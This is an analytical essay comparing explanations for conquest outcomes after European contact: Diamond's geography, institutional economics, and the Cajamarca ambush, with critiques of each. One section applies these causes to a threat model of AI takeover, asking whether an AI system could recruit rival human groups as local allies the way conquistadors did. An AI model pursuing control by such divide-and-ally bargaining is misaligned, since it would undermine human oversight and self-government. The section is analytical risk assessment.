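# Why contact between unequal societies turned out so differently, and whether the causes apply to AI

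## What the rival explanations explain

After Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492, Europeans came into lasting contact with societies on every inhabited continent, and the results varied widely. In Peru, Spanish invaders seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, and Spain then ruled his former empire for nearly three centuries. In West Africa, Europeans traded from coastal ports for about four hundred years, largely on terms that African rulers set, and most of the interior stayed under African rule until the 1880s. In the Indian Ocean, Portuguese fleets took several ports early in the sixteenth century and profited from the trade between them, but won little inland territory.

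Scholars' explanations for this variety mostly answer different questions, though popular discussion usually treats them as competing answers to the same one. Jared Diamond (1997), in *Why Did Human History Unfold Differently On Different Continents*, a talk based on his book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, traced European conquests to the wild plants and animals available to each continent's first farmers. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, emphasized the rules under which people work, own property and govern. Historians of conquest tend to look at the encounters themselves. The political scientist Jason Sharman likewise argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to states too strong to attack.

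### Four outcomes

A contact outcome is what happened to a society after sustained contact with a more powerful one: who conquered whom, how many people died, how the conquerors ruled the survivors, and how rich the place is today. These outcomes don't fit on a single scale from disaster to success, as Australia shows. By Diamond's account, European guns and germs destroyed Aboriginal society. Yet Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in a 2012 exchange with Diamond in The New York Review of Books, count Australia among the rich countries whose wealth needs explaining. Both can be true because the income figure describes the people who live in Australia now, most of whom descend from settlers or later immigrants. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, most peoples survived and threw off European rule, but they remain far poorer on average than Australians.

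The outcome also depends on the end date chosen for the comparison. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The European Presence in Africa Before 1880*, European nations controlled only 10 percent of Africa before 1880. By 1914 they held nearly all of it. A theory of why West Africa escaped conquest therefore explains only why conquest was delayed.

Diamond's talk is about conquest and death. He asks why neither the Aztec emperor Montezuma nor Atahualpa led an army to conquer Europe. He also estimates that smallpox, measles and other introduced diseases killed 95 percent of the Native American population, a figure that depends on disputed estimates of the population before 1492. He says almost nothing about how Spain organised labour in colonial Peru, or why Spanish and British colonies developed such different laws.

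Acemoglu and his co-authors start roughly where Diamond stops. They ask why some countries are much poorer than others, and use colonial history mainly as evidence. European powers imposed different rules on different colonies, which gives economists something close to a natural experiment, a comparison in which one factor differed and others stayed similar without a researcher arranging it. In the best-known application, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* uses the death rates that Europeans faced in each colony to estimate how much its institutions matter for income today. That design takes European control as given, so even if it works perfectly, it doesn't explain why Europeans were able to set the rules.

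Historians of conquest study events in more detail, and they often object to how the large theories tell the story. PBS's film *Guns Germs & Steel* opens its Peruvian episode with 168 Spaniards who kill 7,000 people in one day in November 1532 and take control of the Inca Empire without losing a man. Portal (2019), a web magazine at the University of Texas, warned that reducing world history to such a snapshot turns conquest myths into accepted facts, and pointed out that details of the episode changed in the retelling. Capturing the emperor also did not complete the conquest, since Spain did not subdue the last independent Inca state until 1572. A theory about continents leaves out what happened in those forty years. Diamond acknowledged that he had said little or nothing in his talk about individuals, or about cultural differences unrelated to the environment, but added that his book discusses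 both.

The sharpest disagreement that remains after this sorting concerns present income. Replying in The New York Review of Books to Diamond's review of their book *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the colonised countries that were more prosperous before Europeans arrived are relatively less prosperous now. Because geography stayed the same while fortunes changed, they conclude that geography cannot account for the difference. They add that geographic factors have no significant effect on prosperity once one controls for institutions. Diamond replies that other economists do find such an effect, and he suggests how it could arise. A skilled worker in Zambia who finishes training at thirty can expect about ten productive years before death, compared with thirty-five before retirement in the United States. He calls geography an additional perspective and not an alternative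 one. That is a fair description of his own view, but the two sides still disagree about whether geography has an effect after controlling for institutions.

The choice between geography and institutions as explanations matters for policy, though it has little bearing on why Atahualpa lost. Glen MacDonald argued in his American Association of Geographers column, *Geography, Institutions and the Fate of People and Planet*, that donors who credit everything to geography may spend heavily on infrastructure and neglect social and economic problems that will make it fail, while donors who see only institutions may ignore the obstacles posed by soil and disease.

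The two sides also disagree about weapons, though they are partly addressing different questions. Diamond holds that steel swords, guns and horses repeatedly let a few dozen mounted Spaniards defeat armies of thousands. Sharman calls military innovations insignificant for expansion before industrialisation. But he is disputing the "military revolution" thesis, the claim that competition among European states produced gunpowder technology, new tactics and stronger states, which then made overseas conquest possible. He argues that the overseas expeditions lacked the features that defined this revolution in Europe. Steel swords and horses were in use long before it, so Diamond could be right about them even if Sharman is right about the thesis.

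### Proximate and ultimate causes

Diamond bases his argument on a distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, which most of this literature shares. Proximate causes operate in the encounter itself. For the Americas, his list includes weapons and horses, epidemic disease, oceangoing ships, centralised political organisation, and writing, which carried maps and explorers' reports back to Europe. Ultimate causes are earlier and explain why one side had those advantages. To find them, Diamond traces the inequalities of the modern world back to differences that already existed in 1500, and traces those to different rates of development since about 11,000 BC, when all humans still lived by hunting and gathering.

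Economists also separate proximate from fundamental causes, but they divide them differently. Acemoglu and colleagues treat investment and innovation as proximate causes of growth, and institutions, geography and culture as candidates for a "fundamental" cause. They also mention luck but doubt that it is enough. They quote Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who wrote that innovation, education and the accumulation of capital "are not causes of growth; they are growth". A country that saves and invents more will get richer, but a fundamental cause has to explain why it does more of both.

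Whether a cause is proximate or ultimate therefore depends on what one is trying to explain. Diamond lists writing among the proximate factors when he explains the conquest of the Americas. When he explains why Atahualpa walked into a Spanish trap, in an extract from his book titled *The Conquest of the Incas* (1997), the immediate cause is the emperor's poor information, and literacy becomes part of the ultimate explanation. Political organisation shifts in the same way. Diamond treats it as a product of farming, whereas Acemoglu and his co-authors place political institutions near the start of their causal chain. Much of the argument over the "real" cause arises because authors choose to trace causes back to different points.

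The same point applies to the percentages that the two camps quote, which are not shares of a single total. Diamond credits institutions with perhaps 50 percent of national differences in prosperity, and the timing of the first farming with about half of the differences worldwide. In the working-paper version of their study of settler deaths, Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the income differences across former colonies to institutions. The samples differ, and if early farming helped to create strong states, and those states shaped later institutions, the same income gap counts toward both causes.

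### What institutions are

Acemoglu and his co-authors follow North, who defines institutions as the rules of the game in a society, or "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction". Examples include property laws, labour drafts and limits on what a king may tax. The word does not mean organisations such as banks or universities.

Economic institutions, above all property rights and markets, shape people's incentives. A farmer who expects an official to seize the harvest will not dig an irrigation ditch. On this account, good economic institutions give a broad cross-section of people secure property rights and some equality of opportunity. These are usually called inclusive institutions. Extractive institutions let a small group take what everyone else produces, and they leave most people without property rights or the protection of law.

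Rules that impoverish a society can last for centuries, and Acemoglu and colleagues explain this by who holds political power. People disagree about institutions because different rules make different people rich, and the side with more political power gets its way. Part of that power is de jure, meaning it comes from the constitution or its equivalent. The rest is de facto, and comes from wealth, weapons and the ability to act together. A ruling group could in principle adopt the rules that make the whole society richest and then take a generous share, but nobody can enforce such a bargain. If the group keeps its power, it can break its promises, and if it gives up its power, it cannot be sure that others will keep theirs. So it holds on to the rules that enrich it now, and that wealth renews its power.

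Institutions change when de facto power shifts. In seventeenth-century England, changes in the land market and the growth of Atlantic trade enriched landowners and merchants, who became strong enough to impose limits on the king. Conquest is a far more violent shift that gives nearly all de facto power to newcomers, who then write the rules. Diamond tries to explain why Europeans arrived with overwhelming advantages, and Acemoglu and his co-authors take that arrival as their starting point.

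### How strong a causal claim is

"Disease caused the conquest" can mean at least three things: that disease was necessary, so the conquest would not have happened without it; that disease was sufficient, so conquest would have followed whatever else was true; or only that disease made conquest more likely. A single case can disprove either of the two stronger claims. A conquest without an epidemic shows that epidemics are not necessary for conquest in general, and an epidemic without a conquest shows that they are not sufficient.

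The Portuguese in Asia show that Europeans could dominate a trading system without epidemics. Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016), a review of Roger Crowley's history of the Portuguese empire, stresses that Afonso de Albuquerque gained a hold over Asian sea trade without the help of disease. The case leaves open whether a few hundred Spaniards could have brought down the Aztec or Inca state without epidemics, because controlling sea trade is different from conquering an inland empire.

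West Africa is also evidence against the idea that ships and guns were sufficient. Europeans had both for centuries and stayed mostly on the coast. But they faced two obstacles at once. The encyclopedia entry *Sub-Saharan Africa, European Presence in* cites African states that confined Europeans to ports of trade, and the malaria and yellow fever that killed so many of those who came. We cannot tell from West Africa alone which obstacle mattered more, so we need to compare it with a place that had only one of them. When one looks at enough cases, most of the causes in this literature turn out only to raise the odds of an outcome.

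### A test for transfer

Some writers on AI risk cite the conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control over human societies against human wishes. The strength of this precedent depends on whether the causes of the conquests also apply to AI. Testing a cause means identifying how it worked, listing the conditions it needed, and checking whether those conditions also exist between humans and AI systems.

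The local-allies explanation is that a small force defeats a large society by recruiting part of it. This requires groups within the society that are hostile enough to one another that some will side with an outsider. The outsider must be able to bargain with them and must have something they want. The groups that join must either fail to see that the outsider may end up ruling them too, or accept that risk because a nearer enemy seems worse. The questions for AI are whether rival governments or companies would accept an AI system's help against each other on similar terms, and whether such a system would have aims of its own to pursue through the bargain.

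The conclusion about AI depends on how strong the historical claim is. If a cause was necessary for conquest and its conditions are missing for AI, the precedent doesn't apply. If the cause only made conquest more likely, its absence makes a takeover by AI less likely, but AI systems might still gain control in a way that no conquistador could.

The test doesn't work if the mechanism is described so narrowly, as smallpox or Toledo steel, that nothing from the sixteenth century applies to software, or so loosely, as "an advantage", that everything does. The conditions have to be specific enough that some historical cases meet them and others don't, so Peru has to be compared with places where Europeans arrived with many of the same advantages and did not conquer.

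## Diamond's geographic argument and Cajamarca, 1532

Francisco Pizarro had been a soldier in the Caribbean and Panama for about twenty-five years when he first reached the Inca Empire in 1528. He anchored at Tumbes, a port in what is now northern Peru, found a prosperous and orderly town, and left because he had far too few men to attack it. He returned in 1532 with a licence from the Spanish crown and found Tumbes in ruins.

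The empire had meanwhile fallen into civil war. The emperor Huayna Capac died in the later 1520s, apparently in an epidemic that also killed the son he had chosen as heir. Many historians think it was smallpox, which had reached the mainland with the Spaniards and spread ahead of them, but chroniclers recorded the symptoms years later and the diagnosis remains uncertain. Two surviving sons, Huáscar from Cuzco and Atahualpa from the north, then fought for the throne. In 1532 Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar. Atahualpa was resting with his army near the highland town of Cajamarca when Pizarro marched up from the coast with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback.

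Diamond puts Atahualpa's army at 80,000. Pizarro invited the emperor to meet him in the town square on 16 November and hid his men in the buildings around it. Atahualpa left most of his soldiers outside the town and arrived on a litter, with several thousand attendants who carried few weapons or none. A friar, Vicente de Valverde, approached with an interpreter and a prayer book and demanded that Atahualpa accept Christianity. Atahualpa threw the book to the ground. The Spaniards fired their few guns, rode into a crowd that had almost no way out, and dragged the emperor from his litter.

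The army outside did not try to free Atahualpa. Over the next eight months he ruled from captivity, had Huáscar killed, and filled a room with gold as his ransom. The Spaniards executed him anyway in July 1533 and marched on Cuzco with help from Huáscar's supporters.

At Cajamarca, 168 Spaniards ambushed a mostly unarmed retinue, which is poor evidence of how they would have done against an Inca army in the field. Diamond's claim that a few dozen horsemen could beat thousands therefore rests on four later battles, in which the Spaniards had between 30 and 110 horsemen. His figures come from Spanish accounts, whose writers had reason to exaggerate the enemy's numbers and leave out their own local allies. The horses clearly mattered, though, because Inca foot soldiers could neither outrun a rider on open ground nor easily stop one.

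Diamond also argues that the epidemic was important, because without it the Spaniards would have faced a united empire. That is plausible, but the Incas had no fixed rule of succession, and rival heirs had fought before. Disease made a civil war more likely in the years when Pizarro happened to arrive, but something else might also have started one.

### From steel and horses back to wild grasses

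Pizarro had steel swords, horses and ships, while Atahualpa's soldiers had clubs, slings and quilted armour. Diamond's explanation starts from the fact that swordsmiths, shipwrights, clerks and full-time soldiers do not grow their own food. Farmers have to produce more than they eat, and someone has to collect the surplus. As Frankema (2015) summarises the argument in *The Biogeographic Roots of World Inequality*, surpluses let populations grow, dense populations supported trade and towns, and rulers could then tax them, keep written records and pay for guns, steel and ocean-going ships.

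Farm animals pulled ploughs, manured fields and provided meat and milk, and horses also carried soldiers. Diamond argues that farmers who lived close to their herds also caught animal microbes, some of which evolved into human diseases such as measles, and that large settled populations kept these diseases in circulation. Eurasians died of them for centuries and acquired some resistance. People in the Americas lacked that resistance because they had not been exposed to the diseases.

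So the chain runs back to farming, and from there to the wild species that the first farmers had to work with. Diamond counted two groups. One consists of 56 wild grasses with seeds about ten times heavier than is typical, which made them the most promising ancestors for cereals. The other consists of 148 wild mammals weighing more than about 50 kilograms. Frankema gives the regional totals:

| Region | Heavy-seeded wild grasses | Large wild mammals | Large mammals domesticated |
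|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia (including North Africa for the grasses) | 39 | 72 | 13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | 51 | 0 |
| Americas | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The grasses fit Diamond's argument well, but the mammals need more explanation. At the Eurasian rate, people south of the Sahara would have domesticated about nine species of large mammal, but they domesticated none. Diamond argues that a useful species must breed in captivity, grow quickly on food that is easy to supply, tolerate people, stay calm in an enclosure and follow a leader, and that failing any one of these tests rules it out. Zebras fail because they bite, and many antelopes fail because they panic when fenced in.

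The argument risks being circular, because one can always find a fault in an animal that nobody tamed. The wild ancestor of cattle was large and dangerous too. But Diamond has a good reply, which is that African herders took up Eurasian cattle when they had the chance. Frankema's dates put cattle south of the Sahara by about 7,000 years ago, so a general unwillingness to keep animals can't explain why nobody there tamed zebras.

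The Americas had few animals suited to domestication partly because many large mammals had died out there, including horses, which disappeared around the end of the last ice age. Researchers still argue over how far human hunters were to blame. Riahi (2023) makes extinction central, arguing that animals along the route people took out of Africa evolved together with humans, which left Eurasia with a better basis for domestication. If so, part of what Diamond treats as a continent's natural endowment resulted from when and how people got there.

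This does not yet explain why the conquerors came from Spain. Europeans played no part in inventing farming. Their wheat, sheep and goats came from Southwest Asia, so they benefited from Eurasia's wild species only because crops and animals spread easily. Frankema points out that Diamond's explanation of European power therefore depends heavily on the last link in the chain, the direction in which the continents run. Even if that link holds, the argument predicts only that a Eurasian society would probably cross the ocean with the stronger weapons, not that it would be Spain rather than China.

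### Whether an east–west continent helps

Places at the same latitude have the same day length and often similar seasons. According to the continental axis hypothesis, a crop from the Fertile Crescent, the arc of early farmland in Southwest Asia, could therefore spread a long way east or west with little change. A crop that moved the same distance north or south would meet different frosts, rains and day lengths. Eurasia is widest from east to west, while Africa and the Americas are longest from north to south. In the Americas, plants and animals also had to pass through the narrow tropical isthmus of Panama. People in ancient Mexico made wheeled objects and people in the Andes kept llamas, but neither spread to the other region.

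These examples fit the hypothesis, but Diamond chose them, and the world has too few continents for a statistical test. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller units where the same tendency should appear.

Turchin, Adams and Hall (2006), in *East-West Orientation of Historical Empires and Modern States*, tested Diamond's argument on empires. They reasoned that an army, like a crop, should advance more easily through land similar to its own. They listed 62 land empires that covered at least a million square kilometres at their peak, and took the logarithm of each one's east–west extent divided by its north–south extent, so a positive value means the empire extended farther east–west. Nearly 80 percent of the values were positive, and the average was significantly above zero (t = 4.83, p < 0.001). For 29 large modern states the average was not significantly different from zero, though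 the tendency reappeared when they left out South America.

The sample is mostly Eurasian, which limits its support for Diamond. By the regions in the team's own list, 54 of the 62 empires were Eurasian, seven were African and one was American. An empire on a wide continent has more room to expand east and west, whatever the climate. The one American case, the Inca Empire, is also one of only three that ran strongly north to south. Turchin and colleagues attribute the exception to the Andes, where ecological zones follow the mountains, and they conclude that empires expand most easily within one kind of environment. That makes sense, but it weakens the link to the continent's axis, because the Incas had a long corridor of familiar country on a continent whose north-south orientation should, by Diamond's argument, have been a disadvantage.

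David Laitin, Joachim Moortgat and Amanda Robinson tested Diamond's hypothesis on languages in 2012. They argued that if people and customs spread more easily from east to west, wide countries should have lost more of their original languages than tall ones. According to the Nature report that UNC Libraries excerpted, they compared the share of indigenous languages still in use in 147 countries. Wider countries had lost more, as Diamond would expect, but the effect was small. Dienekes (2012), in *Geographic orientation and cultural homogeneity*, quotes the model's predictions that Mongolia, about twice as wide as it is tall, should have 5 percent fewer surviving languages than roughly square Angola, and that Peru, about twice as tall as it is wide, should have 5 percent more.

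Modern borders are a poor unit for this purpose because governments drew them long after farming spread. Laitin's team partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on artificial areas, according to the abstract in *Geography and Culture* (Bellemare 2012). Scale is a harder problem. Turchin and colleagues expected the climate effect to appear mainly over very large distances, because a small state within one ecological zone can expand equally well in any direction, and many countries are that small. A language can also disappear because a government teaches another one in its schools, which has nothing to do with whether crops and livestock could spread there.

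Economists have looked for effects of the same causes in modern incomes. *Geography, biogeography, and why some countries are rich and others are poor* (Hibbs and Olsson, 2004) starts from the shift to farming about 10,000 years ago, which allowed populations to grow and to support people who did not produce food. A larger study by Olsson and Hibbs (2005) found, according to Frankema, that latitude, climate, and the numbers of suitable wild grasses and large mammals explain a considerable part of today's differences in income per person.

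This supports Diamond's claim about wild species better than his claim about the continental axis. Neighbouring countries share the same prehistoric plants and animals, so a hundred countries provide fewer than a hundred independent tests. *Another, Simpler Look*, a re-examination of the study, found that early technological advantages persisted, but with major exceptions. Centuries of colonial rule also came between the first farms and the modern figures.

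Jamie Bologna Pavlik and Andrew Young came closer to testing the mechanism itself. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Evidence for the Continental Axis Hypothesis*, they object that the language studies show movements of people and Olsson and Hibbs show a correlation with income, but neither measures the spread of technology. They used estimates of which technologies people had adopted in the territory of each present-day country, from ancient times to the early modern period, and tested how far a country's level depended on its neighbours' levels. Neighbours to the east and west generally had a positive influence, and a stronger one than neighbours to the north and south. Of these indirect tests, this one supports Diamond's argument most. But it does not show that climate was the reason, because trade routes and empires in Eurasia also ran east and west.

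### Measuring the barriers directly

All these studies look for consequences of the axis. Chira, Gray and Botero (2024), in *Geography is not destiny*, tested the two assumptions behind Diamond's argument: that customs and techniques spread more easily between similar environments, and that the environments along farming's possible routes are more alike in Eurasia than elsewhere.

To test the assumption about similar environments, the researchers used D-PLACE, a database that records the customs of traditional societies in standard categories. They kept 1,094 mainland societies and scored 67 traits, from the main source of food to rules of marriage and inheritance. They then paired each society with its 100 nearest neighbours and recorded whether the two had the same version of each trait.

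The team then measured how much the environment differed along the way between two societies. It reduced long records of temperature and rainfall to two scales, one running from cold and erratic to warm and steady, the other from dry and erratic to wet and steady. A computer searched for the path from society A to society B that departed as little as possible from the climate at A, and added up the departures. The path goes around a desert where possible, so the total is high only if every route passes through climates very different from A's. The team repeated the search from B to A and averaged the results. It measured the difficulty of the terrain in a similar way.

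Two neighbours may also share a custom because they descend from the same people, or because both copied somebody else. Chira and colleagues therefore included how closely the two societies' languages were related, and how common the trait was among other societies nearby. Many of the original measures rose and fell together, so the team combined them into five before fitting a separate model for each trait. In simplified form the model was:

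log odds of sharing the trait = a + b₁(temperature barrier) + b₂(dryness barrier) + b₃(travel cost) + b₄(common ancestry) + b₅(influence of other neighbours) + terms for the two societies

If Diamond is right, b₁, b₂ and b₃ should be negative. They were mostly negative across the 54 traits that remained after the team dropped traits with too little data, traits that nearly every pair or almost no pair shared, and models that did not converge. Societies with similar climates were more likely to share ways of getting food, building houses and holding property, and to keep the same main type of domestic animal. Travel costs had larger effects than either climate measure, though distance also stands in for how often people met. In 90 percent of the models, the score for distinguishing pairs that shared a trait from pairs that did not was above 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models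 also used ancestry and neighbours to make these predictions, so the score does not show how much climate contributes.

The result was weaker for crops, Diamond's favourite example. Societies separated by large temperature differences were not significantly less likely to share the same major type of crop. Chira and colleagues consider this consistent with an old criticism, that crops can adapt to new conditions, especially with human help. But the categories may be too coarse to tell. The ethnographic atlas behind the database groups all cereal grains together, so if the team kept that coding, a wheat-growing society and a maize-growing society count as sharing a crop.

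To test the assumption about Eurasia, the team took societies in 16 areas where people had domesticated plants or animals independently. It averaged the barriers between each society and its 100 nearest neighbours, then did the same for the 100 nearest societies at least 2,500 kilometres away. Barriers were not consistently lower in the Eurasian areas than in the others. The Fertile Crescent, where Diamond's account begins, had relatively high dryness barriers at both distances because deserts surround its river valleys. Three Chinese areas had low dryness barriers, but two of them had some of the highest terrain barriers to near neighbours. The team repeated the comparison with reconstructed climates from 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and found no clear Eurasian advantage at any date.

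Chira and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They could see that two societies shared a trait, but could not observe it passing from one to the other. Some traits may have spread together, so that a few important ones produced the pattern in the rest. Eurasian societies may also cover larger territories, so placing each one at a single point could exaggerate the distances between them. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Did Eurasia's dominant East-West axis "turn the fortunes of history"?* (2024), Carlos Botero adds that the team does not claim a definitive answer.

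The averages can also hide good routes out of the Fertile Crescent. Farming needed only one or two routes to spread, such as those to the Mediterranean coasts and the Indus valley, but an average over a hundred neighbours counts the Arabian desert against the region even if farmers went another way. The climate measures leave out day length, which Diamond considers important because many plants use it to time their flowering. Although the study shows that Eurasia was not a generally smoother continent, it doesn't rule out that Eurasia had some unusually good routes.

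The axis seems to be the weakest part of Diamond's argument. Similar environments help people share techniques, and some evidence suggests that technology spread more readily from east to west, but no one has shown that Eurasia's climate made the difference. Diamond's counts of wild species don't depend on the answer. Farming spread quickly through much of Eurasia and slowly out of Mexico and the Andes. That difference still needs an explanation, and part of it may lie in the crops. The wild ancestor of maize, for example, had to change over a long period before it became a productive food.

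### Animals, disease and states outside Eurasia

Frankema tests Diamond's argument by comparing Africa with the Americas, leaving Eurasia out. In Diamond's account, both have long north–south axes and had fewer useful species, thinner populations and weaker states than Eurasia. If the argument is right, the two should have similar histories for similar reasons, but Frankema argues that they did not.

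The Americas and sub-Saharan Africa both had fewer people per square kilometre than Eurasia around 1500, but the American population was far more concentrated than the African one. A low estimate for the Aztec Empire gives 25 people per square kilometre, comparable to eastern China or western Europe. The Inca Empire had between 4 and 18. Frankema finds no area south of the Sahara that was as densely populated as the Aztec Empire at that date. He suggests that the Americas were thinly populated on average because people arrived late and found plenty to hunt and gather, which gave them little reason to farm.

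He supports this with long-run growth rates, assuming about a thousand founders on each continent. The American population would have grown by 0.040 to 0.046 percent a year up to 1500, against 0.013 percent in Eurasia and 0.005 to 0.006 percent in Africa. An average growth rate is the logarithm of the total increase divided by the time it took. The logarithms differ little between the continents, while the assumed times vary eightfold, from 25,000 to 200,000 years. The high American rate therefore mostly reflects the assumption that people reached the Americas late. Late arrival remains a serious alternative to Diamond's explanation, but the density of central Mexico is better evidence for it than the growth rates are.

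On disease, Frankema draws on genetic studies that trace many human infections to wild animals. The severe form of smallpox probably came from a virus of African rodents between 16,000 and 68,000 years ago, before anyone kept livestock. Of ten major diseases that crossed the Atlantic after 1492, influenza is the only one in which he finds an undisputed role for domestic animals. His case on measles is weaker, because the measles virus's closest known relative caused rinderpest, a cattle disease. He proposes that the chance of a new human disease depends on the densities of people and animals, the variety of environments and the time available. By most of these measures, Africa was the most likely source.

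Whether smallpox came from a rodent or a cow makes no difference to what happened in Peru, because the Spaniards had lived with the disease and the Incas had not. But if Frankema is right, the deeper cause is how long people had lived in the Old World and how much contact its regions had with each other, and Eurasian farmers' herds matter less than Diamond thought.

Frankema's argument about states is more relevant to Atahualpa. Diamond expects farm animals to help build strong governments, because they raise the surplus that rulers can tax. Yet the Aztecs had no large farm animals, the Incas had only llamas and alpacas, and both ran powerful states. In the West African savannah, people kept cattle, goats and camels, and families were hard to tax because they could move their herds. Rulers there had horses and camels for their soldiers, and they lived largely off long-distance trade. The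 Incas, by contrast, counted their subjects, drafted their labour, and used some of it on a road network of about 40,000 kilometres.

The comparison shows that a strong state can develop with very little livestock, though Frankema does not claim a firm result from so few cases, and he notes that Ethiopia had both ploughing cattle and a durable state. The comparison also complicates Diamond's list of Spanish advantages, which includes centralised government, because the Incas had one too, and theirs helped Pizarro. So much authority rested with one man that a few soldiers who held him could paralyse an army of tens of thousands.

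### Literacy and Atahualpa's mistake

Diamond blames Atahualpa's mistake on poor information, which he blames partly on the Incas' lack of writing. The Spaniards had been conquering Central America for two decades, and eleven years earlier Hernán Cortés had completed the conquest of the Aztec capital after taking its emperor hostage. Spaniards could read about these conquests, but news of them did not reach Atahualpa. Diamond adds that people in a literate society inherit many stories about how others have behaved, which makes them harder to fool.

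Pizarro, however, could not read. Diamond knows this and replies that Pizarro belonged to a literate culture, so he could profit from books that other people had read. That is possible, but he did not need books to plan the ambush. The Spanish had commonly taken local rulers hostage in the Caribbean and Panama, where Pizarro had decades of experience. He could also have heard about Mexico from men who had fought there.

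Atahualpa also had plenty of reports. Inca runners carried messages along the roads, officials kept numerical records on knotted cords, and he had followed the Spaniards' progress for months. An envoy who visited their camp judged them to be poor fighters, and writing that judgement down would not have made it any more accurate. According to Spanish accounts, Atahualpa later told his captors that he had meant to seize them himself, which suggests that he was overconfident, having just won a civil war.

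Atahualpa lacked news from outside the empire. Spaniards had settled in Panama more than twenty years before, roughly a thousand kilometres from the Inca frontier, but the country between was difficult and few people crossed it. Writing would not have helped if nobody carried the letters. This makes isolation more important to the explanation and literacy less so, which fits Diamond's geographic argument rather well. But isolation isn't a complete explanation, because trading rafts did travel along the coast north of the empire, and it is unclear why they brought no useful warning.

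Writing mattered more before and after the ambush than during it. Pizarro needed a written licence from the crown to recruit men and claim the right to govern Peru. In 1534 a printer in Seville published an account of the capture and the ransom, and reports of the gold drew more Spaniards across the Atlantic. These reinforcements helped the Spanish hold Peru, which the original 168 men could not have held for long.

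## New Guinea and the charge of environmental determinism

Diamond opens *Guns, Germs, and Steel* in New Guinea. He was studying birds there in July 1972 when he met Yali, a local politician. Yali asked him why white people had developed so much cargo and brought it to New Guinea, while black people had so little of their own. New Guineans used "cargo" for manufactured goods, from steel axes to umbrellas. Diamond took Yali's question to be about technology, and wrote the book to answer it.

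The anthropologists Errington and Gewertz countered Diamond's history with a different kind of history in *Yali's Question* (2004). In *about yali* (2005), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, they began to explain why they think he misunderstood Yali's question. They believe Yali wanted to know why Europeans refused to treat New Guineans as equals.

Yali knew Europeans well. He served in the colonial police, and during the Second World War he joined an Allied party of twelve on a dangerous intelligence mission to Dutch New Guinea. His neighbours on the coast had worked for Europeans for decades, often on plantations for very low wages. Errington and Gewertz argue that New Guineans valued goods mainly for the relationships created by exchanging them. When Australian prospectors entered the highlands in the 1930s, highlanders at first took them for spirits, and the prospectors' guns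 and steel did not change that. The highlanders began to treat the prospectors as human when the prospectors offered pearl shells, which highland men used to arrange marriages, compensate for deaths and make alliances.

*Pizarro, Millais, Diamond, and Yali*, which collects the pair's posts, extends this to the so-called cargo cults, movements whose members tried to obtain European goods by ritual. On the island of Karavar, where Errington did fieldwork in 1968 and 1972, people remembered meetings in the 1930s at which they had asked why Europeans drove them away like dogs. They hoped that if they had cargo, Europeans would have to respect them.

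This evidence comes from other people in the region, since neither anthropologist ever met Yali. Goods and respect are also hard to separate, and Yali may well have meant both. One reader of the blog doubted that New Guineans would have cared much about contempt from visitors who were no richer or stronger than they were. Geography might explain why Europeans arrived with steel and steamships, but not why planters and officials then treated Yali's neighbours as inferiors. That treatment was a large part of what colonial rule meant to his neighbours.

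### Early farming without large states

New Guinea also tests Diamond's theory, because people there began farming early and independently. His book dates the start of farming to 8500 BC in the Fertile Crescent, 7500 BC in China and 7000 BC in New Guinea, and *Environmentalism and Eurocentrism*, by the geographer James Blaut (1999), used these dates against him. The firmest evidence from New Guinea, planting mounds and traces of bananas at Kuk Swamp in the highlands, is somewhat later, from roughly 5000 BC. Even if farming began only then, New Guineans were farming before anyone in Britain. Yet when Europeans arrived, New Guineans had no large states, writing or metalworking.

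Diamond explains why an early start in farming was not enough by pointing to the crops and animals available to New Guineans. They grew taro, yams, bananas and sugar cane, but had no native cereals and no large mammals to domesticate. Steep valleys and malarial lowlands separated the good farmland, and he estimates that the island never held more than about a million people before colonial rule.

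Diamond also considers root crops poor in protein. Blaut replied that people can make up for this by eating more of them along with other foods. He has a point about diet, but Diamond's argument depends on a surplus that rulers can collect, and tubers are bulky and mostly spoil sooner than grain. Yams are a partial exception. In the Trobriand Islands, off the eastern end of New Guinea, chiefs received them as tribute and displayed them in storehouses. The Trobrianders had hereditary rank, but no state comparable to that of the Inca.

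New Guinea thus fits the theory once we add the type of crop, the lack of animals, the terrain and the small population. But Diamond lists so many handicaps that we can't tell from a single island which ones mattered, or whether he would have found other factors to explain an empire if New Guineans had built one.

The island's later history also only partly supports Diamond. Europeans claimed all of it during the nineteenth century, but few settled there. Papua New Guinea, the eastern half, became independent in 1975, and most of its land still belongs to local clans. Malaria is a good explanation for the lack of settlement in the lowlands, but a weaker one in the highlands, where the disease is much rarer and the climate is mild. Diamond argues that few settled in the highlands because Europeans did not reach the main valleys until the 1930s, when dense populations already farmed them, and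 by then colonial governments were no longer willing to clear land for settlers by killing or expelling the people on it.

That last reason has nothing to do with crops or latitude. A few decades earlier, British officials in Kenya had taken land in the cool highlands for white settlers. Kenya's highlands were easier to reach, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a change in what governments would tolerate helped New Guineans keep their land.

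### The older determinism

Critics soon accused Diamond of environmental determinism, the view that the physical environment largely fixes how societies develop. Geographers dislike the label because their predecessors used the idea to explain the temperaments of whole peoples. Ellen Churchill Semple was one of the most influential American geographers of the early twentieth century. Her *Influences of Geographic Environment* (1911) described northern Europeans as energetic and thrifty and Mediterranean peoples as easygoing and improvident, and attributed the difference to where they lived. She said she avoided the word "determinant", but her examples left little room for other causes.

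Ellsworth Huntington tried to measure the effect in *Civilization and Climate* (1915). He compared the weather with the output of factory workers in Connecticut and the marks of military and naval cadets, and concluded that people work best in a cool, changeable climate. He also asked scholars and travellers, most of them European or American, to rate how civilised different parts of the world were, and found that the highest ratings matched the climates he considered best. The match is unsurprising because the judges came largely from those climates and rated other societies by their own standards.

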